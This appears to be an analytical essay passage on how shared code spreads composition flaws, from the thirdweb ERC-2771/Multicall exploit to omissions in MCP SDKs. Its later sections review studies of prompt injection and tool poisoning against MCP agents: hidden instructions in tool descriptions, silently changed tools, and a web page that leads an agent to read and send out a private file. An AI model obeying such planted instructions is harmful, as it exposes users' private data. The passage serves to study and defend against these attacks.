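At the same exchange rate, the six thefts come to about $210,000. The real total is probably higher, because OpenZeppelin made its list while attacks were still going on and BlockSec describes a series of them after the announcement. Verichains reports "almost a million dollars in damage" but doesn't itemise it. Even that would be less than Revest lost to a single attacker in 2022. The thirdweb flaw is better evidence of how far shared code can spread a composition failure than of how much such failures cost.

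### Whose fault was it?

Thirdweb blamed "a commonly used open-source library" in its announcement but did not name it, to avoid helping attackers. Estoup and Aisenson complain that this wrongly implicated OpenZeppelin's library and caused panic. They argue that ERC-2771 and Multicall "do not require or ensure mutual compatibility", and that the same flaw appeared in many different implementations. On this view, whoever combined the two made the mistake.

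Neither component was faulty alone, as OpenZeppelin said, but OpenZeppelin distributed both in the same library, where a developer could reasonably expect them to be compatible. Dedaub notes that one organisation had developed the overwhelming majority of the affected libraries, though it acknowledges that making libraries work together is very hard. BlockSec goes further and says the original Multicall lacked a crucial step, copying the real caller's address to each call in the batch.

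OpenZeppelin then added that step in version 5.0.1, dated three days after thirdweb contacted it (OpenZeppelin, 2023). The new Multicall checks whether the caller that the contract identifies differs from the immediate caller. If so, Multicall copies the forwarder's ending onto every call, so the last 20 bytes are again the ones the forwarder wrote. The speed of the repair suggests that the two components could have been made compatible all along and that nobody had thought to ask for it.

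Thirdweb was partly responsible because it chose to combine the two standards and offered the combination to customers who could hardly be expected to inspect it, since they had written no code. By mid-December, thirdweb had also attributed the flaw to the combination in its own report, according to Catenaa.

Solady, another contract library, instead left its version of Multicall unchanged and added a warning not to use it unmodified with ERC-2771. Its developers consider it "infeasible and inefficient" to add checks for every standard that puts extra information at the end of a call. They have a point, because OpenZeppelin's repair depends on the contract reporting the length of this extra information, and a developer who invented a similar scheme without reporting the length would bring the flaw back. But a warning only protects developers who read it. OpenZeppelin now provides both the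 repair and a warning, on its documentation page *Meta Transactions*, that a contract using ERC-2771 may misidentify the caller if it runs a forwarded call on itself.

The repair also introduced a new bug. OpenZeppelin's developers duplicated a line while copying the fix to an older edition of the library, so version 4.9.4 ran every call in a batch twice, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-49798*. Someone transferring tokens in a batch could have sent twice the intended amount. OSV's *CVE-2023-49798* (2023) dates the public record of this bug to 8 December, the day the original flaw was disclosed. Version 4.9.5 fixed the duplication.

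### Finding the exposed contracts

OpenZeppelin's monitoring tools searched contracts' event logs. Neither ERC-2771 nor Multicall defines any events, so these tools had nothing to look for.

The standards offered searchers little other help. ERC-2771 requires a function that reports whether a contract trusts a particular forwarder, but a searcher must already know the forwarder's address to use it. In the forum thread on Multicall, *EIP-6357*, a participant asked whether contracts should report their support for it through ERC-165, but John's text doesn't require this. The thread also shows that developers use "Multicall" both for a separate contract that calls many others and for a function with which one contract calls itself. Only the second fits the pattern behind this flaw.

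The searchers therefore looked for the pattern in the published source code of millions of contracts on six blockchains. This method misses any contract whose developer never published the source. Dedaub, which ran some of the searches, also has tools that analyse deployed code.

OpenZeppelin built a self-service checker within three hours, and more than 1,000 projects used it. The checker flagged contracts that imported one component whose name ended in "Context" and another whose name began with "Multicall". Matching names was a sensible shortcut in an emergency, but it would have missed a batching component with a different name, such as the `BoringBatchable` library in the MISO auction.

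### Contracts that nobody could repair

The library update protected only new contracts, and the owners of existing ones had to deal with each of them separately.

The quickest remedy was to stop trusting the forwarder and give up sponsored transactions, but many contracts had no way to do this. Sandford and colleagues had recommended making the list of trusted forwarders permanent so that an attacker couldn't add one. This was good advice, but it also left developers who followed it unable to remove a forwarder. Pausing the contract was also unreliable, because an attacker who could impersonate the administrator might be able to unpause it.

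An owner who could upgrade the contract could remove either component. For most of thirdweb's affected contracts, though, the remedy was to lock the old contract permanently, record who owned what, and issue new tokens from a corrected one. The notice on Celo's forum explains some of the difficulties:

- The record left out tokens that people had deposited in staking contracts or trading pools, and nobody could withdraw them once the contract was locked.
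- A developer who had built the contract for a client and handed it over could no longer lock it.
- Owners had to pay transaction fees for the move, although thirdweb offered to refund some of them.

Token holders could revoke approvals they had given to an exposed contract, but they couldn't stop the contract from accepting an impostor's instruction to transfer their tokens. If the contract's owner had lost interest or disappeared, the tokens stayed exposed.

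Estoup and Aisenson recommend making contracts upgradeable and giving them an emergency stop. This would have helped here, but whoever controls the upgrades can also change the rules of ownership. Sandford and colleagues warn of the same danger in upgradeable forwarders. For an NFT collection that advertises permanent ownership, it's far from clear that this protection is worth the risk.

### Warning owners without warning attackers

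OpenZeppelin coordinated the response with samczsun, Dedaub and another security company, Ironblocks. They first contacted exposed projects privately, and sometimes lost 24 hours because the best way to reach a team was a direct message on Twitter. Estoup and Aisenson now advise developers to publish their source code and put a security contact at the top of it.

The group had hoped to keep the details private for longer. Then it learned of the theft from the TIME pool, and someone briefly posted information about the attack on Twitter. A public explanation would help attackers who hadn't yet worked out the flaw. But skilled attackers could probably infer it from the thefts by then, and many exposed projects still didn't know about it, so OpenZeppelin consulted other researchers and published an explanation.

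Thirdweb's earlier choices are harder to assess. It waited two weeks before telling OpenZeppelin, then announced the flaw publicly the same day, before the library's developers had a repair ready. Thirdweb said at the time that it knew of no attacks on its contracts, according to SiliconANGLE, and the first reported thefts came within days. The announcement may have prompted them, although attackers could also have found the flaw by comparing thirdweb's old contracts with the corrected ones in use since 22 November. Telling OpenZeppelin sooner would have increased the risk of a leak, but the library repair took only three days and could have been ready before the announcement.

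## How far the official MCP libraries follow the MCP specification

Agent developers share code much as thirdweb's customers did. In its July announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. If an SDK omits something the specification requires, every client and server built on it will also lack it unless the developer adds it. These inherited omissions are easier to correct than on Ethereum, because the operator of an MCP server can usually install a newer library. Developers can also write the protocol code themselves, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes, so SDK flaws don't reach every server.

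### A count of 275 clauses

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) argue in *Compatibility at a Cost* that the wording of the MCP specification makes its SDKs less safe. They say most of the specification's rules are optional because it has to suit many kinds of agent. SDK developers then skip these rules, and attackers exploit the omissions.

They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision:

| Kind of clause | Clauses | Share |
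|---|---|---|
| MUST, without conditions | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, under certain conditions | 78 | 28.4% |
| Weaker, such as SHOULD or MAY | 138 | 50.2% |

Yang and colleagues count the last two rows as optional, which brings the optional share of the specification to 78.5%. They include the conditional clauses because developers can avoid triggering the conditions. For example, a rule about web connections doesn't apply to a server that runs only on the user's own machine.

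That reasoning works for a single server but not for an SDK. An SDK that supports web connections meets the condition, and so do developers who use it that way. If conditional MUSTs count as requirements, about half of the specification is mandatory.

### What the ten libraries leave out

The team then checked all ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language. Their program reduced each SDK's code to a list of function calls and the conditions under which each call happens, so that code in all ten languages had the same form. For each clause, a language model chose search terms, read the matching code and judged whether it implemented the clause. If the model's confidence was too low, it searched again, and as a last resort it read the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87.

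The program reported 1,270 omissions. The percentages below come from dividing each library's omissions by the number of clauses of that kind:

| SDK | Clauses missing | Of the 59 unconditional MUSTs | Of the 216 other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 (31%) | 62 (29%) |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 (34%) | 62 (29%) |
| Python | 93 | 17 (29%) | 76 (35%) |
| C# | 98 | 22 (37%) | 76 (35%) |
| Java | 106 | 24 (41%) | 82 (38%) |
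| Rust | 116 | 26 (44%) | 90 (42%) |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 (61%) | 111 (51%) |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 (59%) | 132 (61%) |
| Swift | 170 | 35 (59%) | 135 (63%) |
| PHP | 211 | 42 (71%) | 169 (78%) |
| All ten | 1,270 | 275 (47%) | 995 (46%) |

To measure the program's accuracy, reviewers checked, for each SDK, 20 omissions it had reported and 20 clauses it had marked as implemented. On average, 86% of the reported omissions were real, but in the Python SDK only 65% were. The program found 87% of the real omissions in the samples.

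Scaling each sample up to the whole SDK gives roughly 160 false reports and 180 missed omissions. These errors nearly cancel, so the total of 1,270 is probably about right, even though many individual entries are wrong. The corrected figure for any one SDK is much less certain because each sample has only 20 clauses.

### Does optional wording explain the omissions?

Yang and colleagues conclude that optional clauses are the main cause, because the vast majority of the omissions involve them. The share is indeed 78%. But optional clauses also make up 78.5% of the specification, so this is what one would expect if developers paid no attention to the wording at all. The omission rates show the same thing:

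unconditional MUSTs: 275 ÷ (59 × 10) = 47%

all other clauses: 995 ÷ (216 × 10) = 46%

In six of the ten SDKs, the rate is actually higher for the unconditional MUSTs.

This comparison depends on which column contains the conditional MUSTs. The team's text places them with the optional clauses, and the PHP figures confirm this, since the PHP SDK has 169 omissions in the optional column but the specification has only 138 clauses weaker than a MUST. If the conditional MUSTs were in the mandatory column, the rates would be 20% for mandatory clauses and 72% for optional ones, which would strongly support the team's argument.

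The published table also has some errors. It gives the total of optional omissions as 1,015, but the rows add up to 995, which is also the number needed to reach 1,270. The PHP row covers 284 clauses instead of 275, and the Swift row covers 274. None of these errors is large enough to change the result.

The calculation can't show whether developers treat a SHOULD differently from a conditional MUST, because the study reports the two together. Some of the missing MUSTs may also be requirements that no SDK can meet, such as those for the application that uses it. Still, the evidence doesn't support the claim that optional wording is the main cause of the omissions.

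Omissions vary much more between SDKs than between kinds of clause. The four SDKs with the fewest omissions, Go, TypeScript, Python and C#, are also the four that the project now places in its top tier of support. The simplest explanation is that better-maintained libraries implement more of every kind of clause. If so, changing SHOULD to MUST in the clauses that matter most to security, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would help only if somebody also implemented those clauses.

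### The tool-change notice

The main example is a server that changes its tools while an agent is connected. Under the June 2025 revision, a server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its tool list changes. In the TypeScript SDK, updating a tool through the library sent the notice automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending the notice, but the function for adding a tool didn't call it, so developers had to remember to send the notice themselves.

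A client uses the notice to detect that its copy of the tool list is out of date. Without it, the client may offer the model a tool that no longer exists or fail to offer a new one. A missing notice also matters for security, because a user might approve a harmless tool whose description later changes to include malicious instructions for the model. If the client fetches the new list without having received a notice, nothing prompts it to tell the user. Yang and colleagues call this silent prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read.

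But the notice offers little protection against malicious servers. The server sends the notice, so a dishonest operator can suppress it whichever SDK they use. Even when a notice arrives, it only prompts the client to fetch the list again and doesn't indicate whether the new text is safe. The client would have to provide real protection, for example by comparing the new list with the one the user approved and asking again if anything important had changed. The omission in the Python SDK therefore mainly affects users of honest servers, who lose a useful signal. MCP's security team acknowledged the report and agreed that servers should send the notice "as a best practice", which stops short of calling the omission a vulnerability.

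Some clients have also ignored the notice when a server did send it. *MCP*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a test server that announced a new tool, which remained unavailable until the session restarted. It reports the same behaviour in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Since the July 2026 revision, a client now receives change notices only if it opens a stream and requests them by type, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A server must also state how long its tool list is likely to stay fresh, so a client can estimate when to fetch it again even if no notice arrives. These rules should reduce the problem of outdated lists, but they do less about malicious descriptions, since a client can follow both without showing the user what has changed.

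The new SDKs still leave some of the work to developers. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, part of the Python SDK's documentation, shows the developer adding a tool and then announcing the change in a separate call. In the beta version of the TypeScript SDK, changes made through the library still trigger the notice automatically on local servers, but the Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* tells developers of web servers to publish it themselves. For these servers, the two SDKs now differ little, because TypeScript has moved towards the manual approach.

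A notice can also get lost after the developer has sent it. Large services often run several copies of a server and spread requests among them, but by default each copy of a Python server announces changes only to the clients listening to that copy. Clients connected to other copies receive nothing, and no error appears. Notices sent while a client is disconnected are lost too. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client that reconnects to a local server to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions.

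### Which omissions could an attacker use?

Yang and colleagues had a language model classify the 1,270 omissions, and it labelled 1,265 of them exploitable. An omission counted as exploitable if it would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. Almost every rule in a messaging protocol restricts one of these, so almost every omission meets the test. The 1,265 "potential risks" are therefore little more than the original list of omissions.

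The team submitted 26 reports to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20:

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

The Python maintainers gave five of the reports high priority. They closed the five they hadn't acknowledged, calling them duplicates of an existing proposal for conformance testing, and invited the team to contribute runnable tests to that proposal.

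This is a good response, but we can infer little from it about the other 1,244 omissions. The team describes the 26 as a random sample, yet 20 of them concern the Python SDK, which accounts for only 7% of the omissions. In the public reports, the team deliberately left out any method of attack and described each problem as a missing feature. A "ready for work" label from a maintainer therefore confirmed that the feature was missing and worth adding, but not that anyone could exploit its absence. Only the three private reports went to the security team, and they seem to have been about the tool-change notice and two similar notices.

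Two of the Python reports show how much the omissions vary in importance. One concerned the access tokens that clients attach to their requests. Under the specification, a client MUST NOT send a server any token except one issued by that server's authorization server. The Python SDK checked that a token existed and hadn't expired, but not who had issued it, so a client could send one server a token meant for another. The maintainers gave this their highest priority. The omission was dangerous, but it is a poor example of optional wording because the clause is a MUST NOT.

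The other report concerned pings, short messages that check whether a connection still works. Under the clause, their frequency SHOULD be configurable, but the Python SDK had no such setting. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could overwhelm the other side with pings, but the setting wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker wouldn't use it to limit their own pings. The receiver would need to limit how many it accepts, whereas the ping rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) required it to answer promptly. The maintainers gave this report a low priority.

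The July 2026 revision removed pings, so the missing setting no longer matters for software that uses only the new version. The revision also added stricter rules for credentials. A client that registers with an authorization server MUST store the credentials it receives under that server's identifier and MUST NOT use them with another server. These rules cover the client's own registration credentials, not the access tokens in the Python report, but they guard against a similar mix-up.

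### A stricter check of two libraries

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined newer versions of the Python and TypeScript SDKs against the November 2025 revision and required stronger evidence before counting an omission. It treated the specification's schema and prose separately. The machine-readable schema defines the fields in each message and their allowed values, while the prose covers matters such as what a server may request from a client.

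The researchers compared each rule in the schema with the SDK's code, then gave the SDK a value that broke the rule. For example, one field must hold a number between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 999. For the rules written in prose, they used GPT-5.5 to look for missing checks, then reviewed the surrounding code and ran tests where they could.

| | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Schema rules: suspected gaps | 26 | 18 |
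| Schema rules: confirmed gaps | 11 | 16 |
| Prose rules: suspected gaps | 21 | 18 |
| Prose rules: confirmed gaps | 2 | 3 |

Only five of the 39 suspected prose gaps (13%) were confirmed. In one rejected case, the function the model had read contained no check, but another layer of the SDK blocked the forbidden request.

This figure and the 86% precision in the earlier study measure different things, so this one doesn't by itself show that the 86% was too high. Yang and colleagues asked whether the code implemented a clause, including clauses that were only recommendations. Sun and colleagues concentrated on mandatory rules and looked for evidence that the SDK failed to enforce them. Their method could also miss features that an SDK lacks entirely, because it skipped any prose rule for which it couldn't find related code, and a missing feature may have none. It skipped 28% of the rules for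 Python and 30% for TypeScript. The true number of broken requirements in these two SDKs probably lies between the two studies' counts.

Most of the confirmed gaps look minor. Of the 27 schema gaps, 21 are failures to check that a web address or encoded data has the right format. Five of the schema gaps occur in both SDKs, six only in Python and 11 only in TypeScript, so one SDK may accept a message that the other rejects. This inconsistency arose because developers failed to implement clear requirements, not because the wording was vague. A schema that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1, for example, needs no interpretation. Developers also failed to implement ERC-20's clear rule on transfers of zero tokens.

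The researchers also sent malformed values to 32 public MCP servers written in TypeScript, from providers including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted an invalid website address and an invalid icon address in the client's description of itself, which suggests that servers inherit the SDK's gaps. The test didn't show any harm, and an invalid icon address is unlikely to cause any unless another program tries to use it.

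The servers handled malformed addresses better when the client was asking to read a resource. Eleven didn't support reading resources. Of the 21 that did, 15 rejected the address, five searched for the resource and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request. Many developers, or the frameworks they used, had evidently added a check where a bad value was more likely to matter.

Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the project's own conformance suite, which found none of these gaps. The suite mostly sends valid messages and checks the replies, so it rarely tests whether an SDK rejects invalid ones. The project has announced that the Ruby SDK, which had 167 omissions in the earlier study, now passes all the conformance tests. The SDK has probably improved a great deal, but a perfect score doesn't mean that it implements every clause of the specification.

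### What goes wrong in running servers

Bug reports give a better idea of what happens when a server departs from the protocol in practice. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, analysed 833 discussions of such faults on the code-sharing site GitHub and sorted them into 11 categories. The three largest account for 58% of the faults:

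| Category | Faults | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 192 | 23% | A server for the payments company Stripe didn't offer its tools for handling disputes |
| Data and schemas | 147 | 18% | A tool's result didn't match the format the server had declared for it |
| State and configuration | 143 | 17% | A server returned old data after an update |

Some other faults broke basic rules of message exchange. One server returned a tool's result with an empty identifier, so the client couldn't match the result to its request. A server for the software company CircleCI printed ordinary text into the channel that carried its MCP messages, which interfered with processing them.

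These faults mostly make agents unreliable. The more worrying ones are silent, such as a server that reports success after a tool has failed. An agent might then tell its user that it had saved a file or cancelled an order when it hadn't. ERC-20 tokens that return false instead of aborting create a similar problem, but a token's caller can check the return value. An agent wrongly told that a tool succeeded has to verify the result some other way.

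The researchers also surveyed 55 MCP developers, about 5% of those they invited. More respondents had encountered tool execution faults (73%) than any other kind. Only 40% had encountered missing permission checks, but nearly three-quarters of those who had rated them major or critical. Almost half of those who had seen the other two kinds of security fault in the survey, authentication and token validation faults, rated them minor. This contradicts the researchers' statement that respondents consistently considered security faults severe.

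According to the abstract, the average respondent had experienced 20 of the 27 kinds of fault, but the survey results imply about 12. The higher number may come from an earlier, 45-item version of the list, since the average rate of 44% would give about 20 of those.

The counts don't measure how common each fault is among MCP servers generally, because Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports, and developers may handle security problems privately. Their classification is also not entirely reliable. They cite the same GitHub discussion as an example of three different faults (unlimited requests, an unavailable model provider and missing credentials). Another of their examples is a logging option in a general-purpose web gateway, which has little to do with MCP.

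Most bugs in MCP servers seem unrelated to the protocol. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that 407 of 3,282 bug reports from servers that use the Python SDK, or 12%, were related to MCP. Owotogbe and colleagues inspected 100 candidate reports and found that 80 were about ordinary programming errors.

Neither study traces these faults to particular omissions in the SDKs, and Taraghi and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the SDKs themselves. But a library could prevent some of the faults the studies report. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that SDKs match each response to its request and check a tool's inputs by default. Building these checks into the SDKs would probably do more good than asking every server developer to write them.

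The July 2026 revision should also eliminate some of these faults. In several, a server handled requests before its opening exchange with the client had finished, or lost track of the session identifier. The new version removes both the opening exchange and protocol-level sessions. But servers that still support older clients will need to keep the code in which those faults arose.

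## Formal models and laboratory tests of agent protocols

Researchers can use a formal model of the MCP specification to search for harmful outcomes that its rules allow. This can reveal problems in the specification itself, which checking an SDK against it can't do. Laboratory tests then give some idea of how often a language model would produce those outcomes.

A model checker works on a simplified description of a system, which lists the starting state and the steps each party may take. It tries every sequence of steps up to a set limit and tests after each step whether a required condition, called an invariant, still holds. For a token contract, the invariant might be that no token moves without its owner's permission. If a sequence breaks the invariant, the checker reports that sequence as a counterexample. If none does, the invariant is shown to hold only within the limit, and only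 if the description is accurate.

### Eleven principles for five protocols

Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied this method to MCP and four other agent protocols in *AgentRFC*. They wrote eleven security principles as invariants, including that credentials stop working when a session closes and that every operation leaves a log entry. They reported 33 violations in the specifications and ran 42 tests on live code, but withheld most of the details while they notified the affected developers.

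One principle concerns delegation, in which an agent passes some of its rights to another:

rights A gives to B ⊆ A's original rights

Under this rule, an agent that may read a folder but not delete it can't authorise another agent to delete it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand tasks to one another, has no such rule. The checker found a sequence in which one agent delegates a right and an attacker then passes on more rights than the recipient was granted.

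However, the formula is stricter than the explanation. "Original rights" excludes any rights A received from someone else, so A would break the invariant even by passing on exactly what it had received. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the first agent allowed it.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, published fuller results three months later, with 35 violations and 80 tests. Their results for each protocol add up as follows:

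| Protocol | Purpose | Failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Using tools | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks between agents | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Identifying and connecting agents | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Managing agents' sessions and capabilities | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | Connecting code editors to coding agents | 6 | 1 | 4 |

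The two papers disagree about ANP. The first calls it the "Agent Negotiation Protocol", describes it as the least mature of the five, and criticises its vague sessions and minimal message format. The second calls it the "Agent Network Protocol", passes it on both points, and credits it with the strongest built-in security of the five. The first paper seems to have described a different protocol or misread this one, so its total of 33 is less reliable than the later total of 35.

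The later total is inconsistent too. The summary matrix lists 12 violations as confirmed in code, but the table of test results implies 20, mostly because the two differ on the Agent Client Protocol. All the results also predate the July 2026 revision of MCP. For example, the checker's finding that closing an MCP session doesn't revoke its credentials needs to be restated because the protocol no longer has sessions.

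### Broken rules and missing rules

A violation in these papers doesn't necessarily mean that somebody broke a rule. Zheng and Zhang separate failures to meet a protocol's own MUST from failures to meet its SHOULD, and both from failures to meet requirements that the researchers think the protocol ought to have. Neither paper gives a total for each class, but the second classifies 16 of its 35 violations in the text:

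| What the protocol fails to meet | Violations | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Its own MUST | 2 | MCP (tool outputs and unauthorised requests) |
| Its own SHOULD | 3 | MCP (consent, logging and credentials) |
| A requirement the researchers would add | 11 | Agent Client Protocol (6), A2A (4), MCP (1) |
| Class not stated | 19 | All except the Agent Client Protocol |

Most of the classified violations are therefore proposals for stricter standards. They may be good proposals, but a developer who follows A2A exactly would still fail four of the checks.

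Tests on code confirmed only one of the two violations of MUST requirements. The requirement in question is that MCP servers sanitize tool outputs, which means removing dangerous content. Zheng and colleagues sent five hidden instructions through the reference SDK, and all five came out unchanged. MCP's own example servers for fetching web pages, querying databases and managing code passed on another 11 unchanged.

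The requirement is a clear MUST, but developers may have no reliable way to meet it. A web page that explains how to delete a file can contain the same words as an instruction to delete one, so a server that removed such text would damage legitimate pages. The tests stopped at the server's output, so they don't show that a language model would have followed the instructions.

### Protocols in combination

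Zheng and Zhang's composition principle is that a security property which holds for two protocols separately must still hold when software joins them. If φ is the property and P ∥ Q means the two protocols running together, then:

(P satisfies φ) and (Q satisfies φ) ⇒ (P ∥ Q) satisfies φ

In *AgentRFC*, 20 of the 21 conditions for five protocol combinations failed, compared with 30 of 43 for eight combinations in the later paper. The share is probably lower because 12 of the 43 conditions are controls, not because combinations are safer than Zheng and Zhang first thought. The controls check that the bridge, the software joining the protocols, doesn't exceed its own stated powers. If all 12 passed, 30 of the other 31 conditions failed.

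So many fail partly because no specification covers the bridge. The researchers had to decide what a bridge may do, so the counterexamples show that the standards permit an unsafe bridge, not that developers have built one. Zheng and colleagues tested only two of the eight combinations in code.

Their main example also doesn't quite fit the principle. A hidden instruction enters through an MCP tool, crosses the bridge and gives an A2A agent more rights than it should have. But A2A already fails the delegation principle on its own, so combining it with MCP gives an attacker a new way to reach an existing weakness. In the thirdweb flaw, by contrast, each component worked properly alone.

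Another example in the paper, taken from the security company Snyk, is a better parallel. One MCP server fetches web pages and another reads files. A page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by reading a private file with the second server and sending the contents out through the first. Both servers do what they should. The missing rule is that text from the web must not authorise reading a file, and none of the protocols makes anyone responsible for enforcing it.

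*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a way to secure delegation across MCP and A2A. Each agent in the chain adds a signed block to a token, and a block can only narrow the rights it passes on. The scheme rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own tests. It would enforce the delegation principle, but it wouldn't help in the Snyk example, where the agent was allowed to read the file but read it for the wrong party.

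### Prose that changes what an agent does

A model checker can establish that a hidden instruction could lead an agent to read a private file, but not how often a language model would follow it. That depends on how the language model interprets the text. Rewriting a tool's description may therefore change an agent's behavior even though no code has changed, while deployed contracts run exactly as coded and would behave the same if every comment in ERC-721 were replaced with nonsense.

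A tool's description can fail to match its code even without an attacker. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code. It flagged 1,907 tools (11%), and 775 of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Some of their developers may not have known that the Python SDK takes the description from a comment in the code and leaves it blank if there is no comment.

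One tool described as a weather forecaster looked up exchange rates. Another was described as requiring the user's approval before sending an order to a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. The same code might be correct in a tool with an honest description. The most common problem, found in 35% of the flagged tools, was code that did less than the description said it would.

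The true number of misleading descriptions is probably lower than 1,907. Shi and colleagues tested their detector on 400 real tools, and their published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions, or about 4%. Accurate descriptions are far more common in the full collection, so the same error rate would produce many more false alarms there:

- If x tools are really inconsistent, the detector should flag about 0.975x + 0.039(17,030 − x).
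- Setting this equal to 1,907 gives x ≈ 1,320, or about 8% of the tools.

That still leaves many tools that an agent could misunderstand. Shi and colleagues inspected individual cases by hand but didn't measure how often the errors caused harm.

### Does MCP make attacks easier?

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to separate MCP's contribution from the general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions. They ran 847 attack scenarios, mostly adapted from existing benchmarks, against agents that used MCP and against agents that called the same tools directly. The share of successful attacks was much higher with MCP:

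| Attack | Direct calls | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a document or other data | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attacks that spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Prompts sent by a server to the client's model | Not possible | 67.2% |

The share of attacks that succeeded also rose with the number of connected servers, from 58% with one malicious server among two to 78% with one among five.

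It isn't obvious why MCP makes such a difference in the first two rows. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools, planted text and prompting strategy the same, so the models presumably read much the same words either way. The last row is easier to explain, because MCP's sampling feature lets a server send prompts to the client's model, and none of the three applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined marked these prompts as coming from a server.

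The paper also criticises MCP because servers declare their own capabilities and nobody verifies the declarations, much as Ethereum contracts report their own interfaces through ERC-165. A server could declare that it only supplies documents and later start sending prompts. The criticism is reasonable for the December 2024 text the paper studied, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of false declarations separately.

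Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, adds certificates for capabilities, authenticated messages, labels showing where a prompt came from, and a check before data passes between servers. It reduced the overall success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The result for attacks between servers looks too good, though. Maloyan and Namiot compared three policies:

| Policy on data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
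|---|---|---|
| Always allow it | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is described as asking the user by default, but its reported attack success rate of 8.7% matches the policy of never allowing the request. A real deployment would probably have to accept either more successful attacks or fewer completed tasks. Even the result for asking the user assumes that users read each request carefully.

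This experiment tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, although the comparison between MCP and direct calls might still hold.

### The application or the model?

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven finished applications instead. In November 2025, they connected each one to a server whose tool descriptions contained hidden instructions. The four attacks were meant to read private files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a remote script.

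| Application | Model | Blocked | Partly succeeded | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

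Five of the seven applications did nothing to check tool descriptions, and the other two made only partial checks. MCP doesn't require any.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their table doesn't establish this. Cursor, by far the worst performer, ran a changing selection of models, so either the application or the models could have caused its failures. Many of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused, and two more failed only because a text terminal can't display a disguised link. Cursor and Cline also ran the remote script only when explicitly instructed to, so it is less clear how much effect the description alone had.

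In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test, described in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tried 45 attack scenarios on combinations of 18 models and 12 frameworks, most of which were libraries for building agents. The agents used working tools, and a monitored server recorded any attempt to send it a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict.

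The runs counted as "succeeded" had quite different outcomes. The monitored server received the secret in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In most of the other successful runs, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the test setup prevented any data from leaving the machine. Without that restriction, the number of runs that leaked the secret would have been somewhere between 255 and the total counted as successes.

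Nine of the frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while the rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%. These results suggest that the choice of model affects the success rate far more than the choice of framework. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hidden instructions, so there was little to make their rates differ.

However, the frameworks may differ more than they appeared to. For a single model, the success rate typically varied by about 10 percentage points among those nine frameworks, and for Llama 4 Maverick it varied by 36.5 points. Fourteen of the scenarios also gave the malicious tool the same name as a legitimate one. The framework Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names, which helped reduce its overall rate to 16.6%. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the tools when names clashed, so Shaikh and Montaruli wrote connecting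 code that kept the malicious tool, which may have removed some accidental protection.

The specification only recommends that clients tell identically named tools apart, but the Pydantic AI result shows that refusing duplicates stops a whole class of attacks without anyone having to interpret tool descriptions. Scanning the descriptions worked less well. A simple scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, most of those nine because they mentioned another tool from the same server.

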